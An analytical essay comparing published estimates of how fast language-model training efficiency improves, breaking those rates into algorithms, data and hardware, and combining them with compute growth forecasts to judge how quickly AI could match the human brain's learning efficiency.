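Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year". His team had put it at 1.68x/year in a 2020 paper, and he thought it had sped up a lot since. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements that make training more efficient, usually by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. His examples compare the dollar cost of training a model to reach a fixed score on coding tasks. He gave no data or uncertainty range, but he has seen far more unpublished results than any outside researcher.

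Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some things twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity that it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore the share to 60%, they may count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. But the company is only using each chip as well as it did before, and anyone tracking its total compute has already counted the new chips. Byrnes also points out that fourfold progress a year would come to 16,000-fold over seven years, which he finds absurd. This objection is weaker because Amodei was guessing the rate in 2025 and thought it had been lower before.

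Byrnes's own figure is about 30% a year since 2018. It covers only the core learning algorithm, so it is not an estimate of the whole yearly fall in the compute needed for training. It leaves out better data, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a later correction to how developers balanced model size against data.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models on a whole benchmark by combining archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

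Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of competition by looking only at models that anyone can download and host, because a company that charges far above cost for such a model will lose customers to another host. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware prices, which left about a threefold improvement a year from algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a rate of 3.22-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The rate also depends heavily on the score. Before these adjustments, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on that test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

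A rate of threefold a year is almost the same as the 2024 baseline, mostly by coincidence. Training compute is roughly six times the product of the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, while the compute per output token depends mainly on the number of parameters. Halving a model's size and training it on twice as much text therefore leaves training compute unchanged but halves the cost of running the model. Byrnes thinks distillation into smaller models explains most of the fall in running costs.

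### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a larger set of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effects of compute, release date and developer. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 or 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But all of the reduction had happened by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and the last period added none.

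The same dataset also contains much faster rates. Among the major developers, the smallest training run needed to reach a modest score of 15% shrank 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold. The best model's training compute, by contrast, grew almost 5,000-fold, which was more than enough to explain its entire gain in score. Much of the disagreement between published rates can therefore come from the choice of models, even when the test and the years are the same. The compute figures for top models such as GPT-4.5 are uncertain, because they are guesses by outsiders.

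Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varies widely among a single developer's models. After adjusting for compute and release date, they found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. This is a problem for any method that tracks record-setting models, as MIRI's does. The first model to reach a threshold may be inefficient, while later ones enter the sample because they are unusually efficient. As more models come out, the best of them would look better even if the typical model did not improve.

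The slowest rate among the new measurements comes from a competition to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. Entrants must use the same data and roughly the same model size. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the results as a guide to progress since GPT-2 in 2019, and finds that the number of operations needed fell about 1.6-fold a year, or 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data and better use of data. Every entry has a full public record, which makes this evidence unusually clean, but the models have only 124 million parameters. Some of the tricks may not work at larger sizes, and improvements that only help in large training runs would not show up.

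In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Unlike the 2024 baseline, this estimate is meant to include training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. Developers publish so little about the compute for that stage that nobody has a good measurement of it. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject up to September 2026, contains no newer overall rate.

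Several other recent publications give rates without adding new measurements, and when they agree, it is usually because they share a source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2-fold to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study, which matches the interval of the 2024 baseline. *The Closing Window* (2026) combines that baseline with MIRI's estimate to give 3-fold to 60-fold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) quotes the 6-fold rate from the Rosetta Stone paper. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates about 4.5-fold from existing evidence.

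### The rate that fits the gap

Converting a gap in training compute into years requires a rate of progress in training efficiency, so rates based on running costs don't apply. Rates based on benchmarks fit better than rates based on prediction error, because benchmarks are closer to measuring human-level performance. Benchmarks are still only a rough stand-in for the work of a top human expert, but no one has measured a rate of progress for that work.

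The choice between frontier and catch-up progress depends on whether an AI has already reached the relevant level of capability. Until one has, developers have no stronger model to distil from, so a catch-up rate would be too fast. In Greenblatt's scenario, an early brain-like AI has already matched top experts, though inefficiently. Other developers could then distil it, and the compute needed to train a human-level AI might fall at something like a catch-up rate. Arguably, this is the fair comparison with a person, even though it leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, because the 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime also leaves out the computation done by the brains of everyone who taught that person.

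Takeoff means going far beyond human level, and distillation helps much less with that. It makes existing abilities cheaper, but it doesn't let a developer with the same budget train a model better than the best existing one. That requires a better learning algorithm or better data, so the frontier rate is the right one to use. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon many other groups could afford a human-level AI.

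The Rosetta Stone rate of sixfold a year is the closest match, because it describes the training of the most capable models and leaves out those known to be distilled. It is imprecise, though, and using it alone would be a mistake. The 2.8-fold baseline is a reasonable slower case, and Epoch AI's tenfold rate a reasonable faster one, since post-training has become more important.

The table gives each rate in three equivalent units. For a yearly factor *r*, the halving time in months is 12 × log(2) / log(r), and the number of orders of magnitude per year is log10(r).

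| Estimate | What stays fixed | Factor per year | Halving time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year | Range (factor per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core learning algorithm only | Performance in general | 1.3 | 32 | 0.11 | None given |
| Gundlach, training competition | Prediction error, data and approximate model size | 1.6 | 18 | 0.20 | None given |
| Gundlach, with better data | Performance of a small model | 2.2 | 11 | 0.34 | None given |
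| 2024 baseline, from Epoch AI | Prediction error | 2.8 | 8.0 | 0.45 | 1.8 to 5.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, running costs | Benchmark score | 3 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks completed | 3.5 | 6.6 | 0.54 | 2 to 40 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score | 3.5 | 6.6 | 0.54 | None given |
| Amodei's guess | Score on coding tasks | 4 | 6.0 | 0.60 | None given |
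| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 4.6 | 0.78 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best algorithms | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 9 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Capability in general | 10 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catch-up, median | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 16 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
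| MIRI, catch-up, weighted mean | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 57 | 2.1 | 1.8 | As above |

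## Checking what the measured rate consists of

Researchers calculate most of the published rates by subtracting the effect of extra compute from overall progress. The remainder could come from better learning algorithms, cleaner text, text chosen to resemble the tests, or an old invention that helps more as training runs grow. Not all of these would help AI learn as efficiently as a person does, so it matters how much each one contributes.

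### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 baseline implies for 2012 to 2023. They used ablation, starting with a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) built from modern components, replacing one component at a time with an older version, and retraining the model. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

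The individual gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range) earlier in each layer. AdamW, the modern rule for adjusting parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler rule, and a newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changes to the schedule for the size of the parameter adjustments made less than 5% difference.

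The gains also don't multiply. Their product, including the gain from replacing the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) with the transformer, is a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. An old component in a modern network has the same problem, so its replacement looks more valuable than it was.

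They could not easily test some other changes at this size, so they took estimates from the literature: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

### Gains that grow with the training run

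Most of the missing improvement appeared when they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the transformer's advantage. Extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

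A second change also matters more at large scale. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this, known as Chinchilla scaling, was worth another 3.7-fold at 2023 compute. Everything else came to 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. By that measure, the 352-fold gain from a single change accounts for 72% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

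An improvement like this is scale-dependent, meaning that its benefit grows with the size of the training run. Measured progress can therefore continue even when no algorithm changes. Suppose a transformer trained with 100 units of compute performs as well as an LSTM trained with 1,000, so the transformer is ten times as efficient. Two years later, developers train the same kind of transformer with 10,000 units, and an LSTM would need a million units to match it. The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold, or 3.2-fold a year, with no change in the algorithm. Matching the first transformer still takes 100 units, so a gap between AI and people at a fixed level of performance would not have narrowed.

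The measured rate therefore depends on the choice of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and by 0% a year compared with ordinary transformers. Using a rate measured against LSTMs and then adding compute growth separately would count part of that growth twice.

It is less clear how badly this distorts the 2024 baseline. Byrnes thinks the baseline is mostly an artefact of the method. A commenter on his post disagreed, because the data include many models of different sizes after 2018. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. The commenter also called the results very noisy, though. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepted that most estimates, including his own, had left out scale dependence.

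Forethought wrote in a 2026 essay on data bottlenecks that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. A calculation in its notes on scale-dependent algorithms gives about the same figure. In an earlier version of the Gundlach results, the gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did historically, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The logarithm of 155 is about half that of 21,400, so progress at fixed compute would be about half as fast. If the revised total of 3,360-fold for 2023 replaces the 21,400, it would be about 60% as fast.

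Even the 155-fold gain comes mostly from the one-time switch to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, after the switch, Gundlach calculates that the experiments predict a gain of 2.85-fold at small scale, or about 1.3-fold a year.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes reached the same rate of 1.3-fold a year in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but he relied heavily on the Gundlach experiments, so his result does not independently confirm it. He divides progress since 2018 into five kinds.

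| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts designs, better rules for adjusting parameters | Under 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer and Chinchilla scaling |
| Longer context | Storing less data for each token, so that a model can handle long documents | Probably very important, but he gives no number |
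| Fitting the software to the hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, spreading work across chips | Perhaps 20-fold from a careless starting point, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, text generated by other models, filtering | Important, but he gives no general number |
| Changes that are not efficiency gains | Training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, images, tools | None |

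Byrnes's figure of 9 for the core algorithm is a rough product of three factors: up to 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5 for five components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for everything they left out. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and he asked for corrections. His first version put the total at 3 to 5, and he raised it after commenters listed techniques he had missed.

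His argument about hardware is stronger. A chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity, so gains from using more of that capacity have to run out. A commenter's figures show little improvement: a training run in 2019 used 30% of its chip's theoretical capacity, Google's PaLM used 46% in 2022, and Meta's Llama 4 used 39% in 2025.

The last row of the table is the most debatable. If training on human feedback or long reasoning lets a small model match a larger one, it reduces the compute needed for that performance. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute, although they cost more to run. It makes sense to exclude these gains from a rate that describes the learning algorithm, but not from one that describes test scores.

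Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2. His factors for hardware prices, optimisation, learning algorithms and data multiply to 600, but he chose them knowing the total. The check shows that his account is possible, though a different split could fit just as well.

The hardware factor, for example, may be too low. Byrnes used a factor of 6, from a general trend in chip prices, while Gundlach compared the chips used for GPT-2 with the type used for nanochat and got about 10. Using 10 for hardware and Byrnes's 2.5 for optimisation leaves a 24-fold gain for algorithms and data together, or about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold on Byrnes's numbers.

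### What the small experiments leave out

One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. The missing ones included Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, which the commenter thought was worth about a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that the paper was meant to explain progress up to the first half of 2023, and that Muon and most of the others came later. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it gives less support for using the results as a rate for 2026.

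Mixture-of-experts designs are a bigger problem, because the paper did count them but may have underestimated their gain. The Forethought notes cite two other studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and one that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These results don't agree well, because both studies found that the gain grows with compute, yet the larger gain is at the smaller scale. But replacing the paper's factor of 2 with 7 would raise its total from 3,360 to almost 12,000 and close most of the gap to 22,000 on a log scale.

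Ho's main objection is that the experiments were too small. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure relies on extending a curve across about five orders of magnitude, which he called "heroically extrapolating". Small errors grow over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the difference between the two curves' slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the 72% share could easily be wrong.

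Ho also pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't explain that, and he thought the cause was probably better data. He kept his best guess of tenfold a year but said he wasn't sure the numbers added up.

Some innovations may also be impossible to find without large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the most important innovations used by the Chinese company DeepSeek work best at scale. One critic replied that the three largest advances the piece identifies were all first developed at tiny scale. Both claims can be true. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is already visible in models with a few million parameters, and it grows as models get larger.

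The NanoGPT speedrun, a training competition for small models, gives another view of the innovations that the ablations missed. Between May 2024 and March 2026, entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up and a rate of more than sixfold a year. METR (2026) sorted the 77 records by where the ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented during the competition only 1.6-fold. Developers of much larger models have since adopted one of those inventions, Muon.

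Most of the speed-up therefore came from catching up with research that already existed, so it makes sense to spread the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, as Gundlach does, which gives 1.6-fold a year. That is still a roughly 30-fold gain from better training methods on fixed data, three times Byrnes's upper limit for the core algorithm. Some of that gain may not carry over to larger models, but Gundlach also suspects that the ablations missed some real innovations. The true rate for the core algorithm is probably between 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold a year, unless large models have benefited from innovations that don't show up in small experiments.

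### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that forecasters were crediting algorithms with gains that came from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from two years earlier but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it written by other models to teach the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge compares the two to a child who wandered in from the jungle and a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. The second child will score much higher even if both are equally bright.

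Millidge had no measurements, but he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes a very similar experiment. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, or 1.51-fold a year, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year.

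If the gains from data and recipes were independent, upgrading both should have given a 44-fold gain. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years, so it is hard to say exactly how much belongs to each. Data contributes more whichever is upgraded first. New data give a 12-fold gain, after which new recipes add only a factor of 1.25, whereas new recipes give a 3.7-fold gain, after which new data add a factor of 4.

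This result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. On the other hand, leading developers spend heavily on expert-written examples and text generated by other models, which the experiment left out.

Gundlach is more sceptical about data quality and puts its contribution since GPT-2 at only two- to fourfold for a collection of fixed size. He argues that part of GPT-2's inefficiency came from how OpenAI used its data. The model trained on the same small collection perhaps ten times, whereas a modern developer would use a larger collection once. He finds the case for data stronger on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

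Whether better data brings AI closer to human learning depends on the standard of performance. If the standard is doing work that experts already know how to do, gains from better data count in full, because a model that reaches that level with a tenth of the compute is ten times as efficient to train.

If the standard is learning an unfamiliar job, most of these gains don't help, because somebody would first have to write examples for that job, and a new employee manages without them. Millidge took the need for so much expert-made data as a sign that models still lack the core learning ability that a general AI would need. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, likewise doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, as opposed to receiving better and more varied data. The closest available measurement of that improvement is the gain from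 newer recipes on the same text, which is slow at 1.24-fold a year.

Better data may also help less once AI passes human level. Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks describes a "human-quality ceiling", the best material that developers can get from experts and from things people have built. Filtering and expert demonstrations bring data closer to that ceiling. Going beyond it requires creating material better than any that exists, which should be slower, though Forethought doesn't expect progress to stop. It adds that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so the effect is probably small if progress in those fields hasn't slowed.

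### Which rates are defensible

The low end is about 1.3-fold a year. This is the right rate for asking whether steady improvement of the learning algorithm, without another change as large as the transformer, would reach the brain's efficiency. Byrnes's estimate, the ablations for 2019 to 2023 and the comparison of training recipes are all close to it, but all three have the weakness that they rely mostly on small models. At this rate, a 1,000-fold gap would take 26 years to close, four times as long as at the baseline rate.

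A rate of 1.6-fold is defensible for the same purpose for someone who trusts the speedrun more than the ablations. Gundlach estimates that including better data raises it to about 2.2-fold. The baseline of 2.8-fold is harder to defend as a rate for the learning algorithm, because some of it probably comes from running old inventions at larger scale.

For leading models, 6-fold to 10-fold is still a reasonable rate of decline in the training compute needed to reach a given test score. Applying that rate to the brain gap also assumes that developers can keep improving the data and the later stages of training at the same pace, and that matching a person means doing well on tasks for which they can prepare such data. Rates above 10-fold are mostly catch-up rates, which apply only once some AI has reached the given level.

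## Adding the growth of computing power

Developers can make up for an inefficient algorithm by using more compute. If an early human-level system needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime, training it would take 10^27 FLOP. That is about twice as much as Grok 4's training run took, and a large developer could soon afford it.

Covering the gap means using enough computing power to make up for the brain's efficiency advantage, and it determines when AI first matches human performance. Closing the gap means improving the algorithms until training takes no more compute than a human lifetime, and it determines when AI matches people with the brain's efficiency. Closing a 1,000-fold gap takes 6.6 years at the baseline rate of algorithmic progress, 2.8-fold a year. Covering it only requires the largest known training run to double, which takes about five months at the current rate of growth.

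One rich company could have human-level AI by using enough computing power to make up for the efficiency gap, because it can train a model once and run many copies. How many other groups could afford to train one depends on how much the gap itself closes. Byrnes's picture of a human-level AI trained on a single gaming chip requires the gap to close completely or almost completely.

### Growth in effective compute

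Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth factors multiply too. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold. In orders of magnitude a year, that is 0.70 plus 0.45, or 1.15. Doubling times don't add this way, so if training compute doubles every 5.2 months and the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, effective compute doubles about every 3.2 months.

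If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes 2.6 years. Matching people would take that long if it required 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training runs. This is a much more pessimistic assumption than a 1,000-fold gap with the brain, because that gap is measured from the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, and the largest runs are already hundreds of times bigger.

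The assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters less when compute is growing too. With algorithmic progress alone, raising the rate from 1.3-fold to 10-fold a year closes a gap almost nine times faster. If compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 6.5-fold a year in the slow case and 50-fold in the fast one, so the fast case closes the same gap only about twice as fast. Combining the two rates counts some growth twice if the algorithmic rate includes scale-dependent improvements, because those come from the same increase in compute.

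### Which growth rates belong in the sum

Epoch AI publishes growth rates for many quantities related to compute, but only the first in this table belongs in the sum.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Relation to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | Multiply by algorithmic progress |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | Already part of training compute |
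| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold | Already part of training compute |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | Limits future training runs |
| World stock of AI computing power, in 2025 | 3-fold | Limits future training runs |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | Pays for training, experiments and serving customers |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | The same |

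Epoch AI gives the fivefold rate a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rate, and Epoch AI had earlier measured four- to fivefold growth. The trend is less certain for the past two years, because developers have disclosed little about their largest runs.

Training compute grows because developers use more chips, use faster chips, and train for longer. Epoch AI measured all three for large models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, and training time 1.53-fold. Multiplied together, these give 3.6-fold growth a year. This is a little below the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute over the same period, partly because some models are missing data on one or more factors. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 41% of the combined growth, training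 time for 33%, and chip speed for 27%.

The fivefold annual growth in training compute already includes faster chips. Cost figures support this, since spending 3.5 times as much on training, with each dollar buying 1.5 times as much computation, gives 5.2 times the compute. Multiplying the fivefold growth by the improvement in chips would therefore count that improvement twice. Also multiplying by the growth in the world's chip stock and in Anthropic's spending would put compute growth at about 90-fold a year and effective compute growth at 250-fold. A 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would then seem to take 15 months instead of 2.6 years.

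Some of these factors do multiply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from a 1.35-fold improvement in chips and a 1.65-fold increase in the number produced. That is a sound calculation because each factor describes a separate cause. (The forecast was too low for 2025, when the stock tripled.)

Chip performance per dollar belongs in a separate calculation of how fast the dollar cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance falls. Its long-run growth is about 1.3-fold a year. The newer figure of 1.5-fold covers a period in which, according to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Multiplied by the baseline rate for algorithms, these figures imply that the cost falls 3.6-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

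Company spending is also a poor measure of training compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But part of that money went to answering customers' requests, and much of the rest to experiments, so a company could quadruple its spending without training a larger model.

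### Keeping the chips busy

Another kind of double counting comes from engineering work that keeps chips busy. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model.

Utilisation tends to fall when a developer connects more chips, and Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted the work of restoring it as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives the example of a company that buys chips that do low-precision arithmetic faster. Its engineers then adapt the training method to use that arithmetic. If costs fall 1.3-fold as a result, the engineers may credit the algorithm, while an outside analyst credits the chips.

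Utilisation has not risen a lot over the years, as it would have if such gains added up. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's post, gives figures for 2019 to 2025 that all lie between 30% and 55%. The highest comes from MegaScale, a 2024 system that used 12,000 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 reached only 38 to 43% the same year. Epoch AI found a slight upward trend of 1.1-fold a year in a sample of only 22 models.

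Recent figures are no higher. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports average utilisation of 32.9% for a new training system on clusters of up to 12,288 chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% during pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the time lost to restarts. High utilisation is harder to reach with these models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and on the B300, which has a much higher peak speed. The low figures therefore don't mean that the engineers did worse work. They suggest that most of this effort goes into keeping up with larger clusters and faster chips.

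How much the double counting matters depends on how researchers measured progress. Ho and colleagues counted the operations used in training, which utilisation doesn't change. Amodei's guess of fourfold a year describes dollar costs, so it could include restored utilisation, though nobody outside Anthropic can check. If restored utilisation accounted for a factor of 1.5, the remaining algorithmic progress would be 2.7-fold a year, close to the baseline, and effective compute would grow 13-fold a year rather than 20-fold.

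### How long compute can keep growing

Bengio and colleagues write that the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times more training compute by 2030 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Elsewhere in the same report, they give 125-fold growth by 2030 without hard limits in energy, chips or data. The two figures seem to differ mainly in how many years they cover, since fivefold annual growth compounds to 3,125-fold over five years and 125-fold over three. At the end of 2026, three years remain before 2030, so 125 is the right multiplier for the trend.

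Chip production probably allows training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for those three years. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a training run of 2 × 10^30 FLOP, 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, is possible by 2030. At the fivefold rate, the largest run would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 6 × 10^29 three years later. Multiplying the 2026 value by 3,000 instead would give about eight times the estimated limit.

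Power looks manageable too, at least until 2030. The largest runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by then, and Bengio and colleagues think planned construction in the United States can probably support about 10. Funding is harder, because a gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so 10 gigawatts would cost $380 billion. The computation for a leading training run cost about $500 million at the start of 2026. At 3.5-fold growth a year, it would cost $75 billion four years later.

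So far, lenders have been willing to finance the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google made most of that debt safer by agreeing to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without such support, but at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. This is good evidence that financing won't stop growth immediately, but weaker evidence that lenders would provide ten times as much, especially since Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the biggest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow within months.

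Growth in training compute could first slow because training runs stop getting longer. A developer that waits before starting a run can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain length, it does better to start later and train for less time. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Training time has been growing 1.4-fold a year. If it stops growing, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

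They may struggle to do so. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year). Developers can train across several sites, but they still need enough chips, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

The leading companies have been able to grow their computing power faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute had less than half between them. OpenAI's computing power had been growing fourfold a year, while the world's had been growing threefold. If the top two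 companies began with 20% and these growth rates continued, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

After that, the leaders could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require worldwide spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling alone would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of current world economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

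In 2025, Epoch AI predicted an earlier slowdown because larger projects take longer to build. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of delay, which would move a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's spending was growing 2.2-fold a year, but the newer measurement is threefold, so the slowdown had not shown up in spending by late 2026. But new chip factories take four or five years to build, and companies have not yet reached the scale that would require many of them.

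### What slower growth would do

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. If this means that the logarithm of compute grows that much more slowly, yearly growth would fall from fivefold to between 1.5- and 1.7-fold. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so compute would grow at roughly the lower rate if spending stopped growing. At that rate, with algorithms still improving 2.8-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, and a 1,000-fold increase would take 4.8 years instead of 2.6.

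Algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate, though, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, models algorithmic progress as depending on compute for experiments, with new ideas getting harder to find. In this model, after an adjustment period, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Halving the growth rate of all research compute therefore halves both terms in the sum.

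In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI will be able to do software tasks that take a person a month, at a 50% success rate, in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

In this model, only better algorithms close the gap, but algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. If growth in compute fell to a quarter of its present logarithmic rate and stayed there, algorithmic improvement would eventually fall from the baseline 2.8-fold a year to 1.3-fold. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap would take about 27 years to close, instead of 6.6.

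The model probably overstates the effect, because it treats experimental compute as the only limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and it rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more chips. If AI systems can find better algorithms with the same number of experiments, algorithmic progress could keep its pace, or even accelerate, while compute growth slows.

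## Converting a gap in data efficiency

The rates in the previous sections describe how fast the compute needed for training falls, so they can't be used to convert a gap in data into years. A leading model is trained on around 100,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads by adulthood. Applying the baseline compute rate of 2.8-fold a year to that gap would give a meaningless figure of about 11 years.

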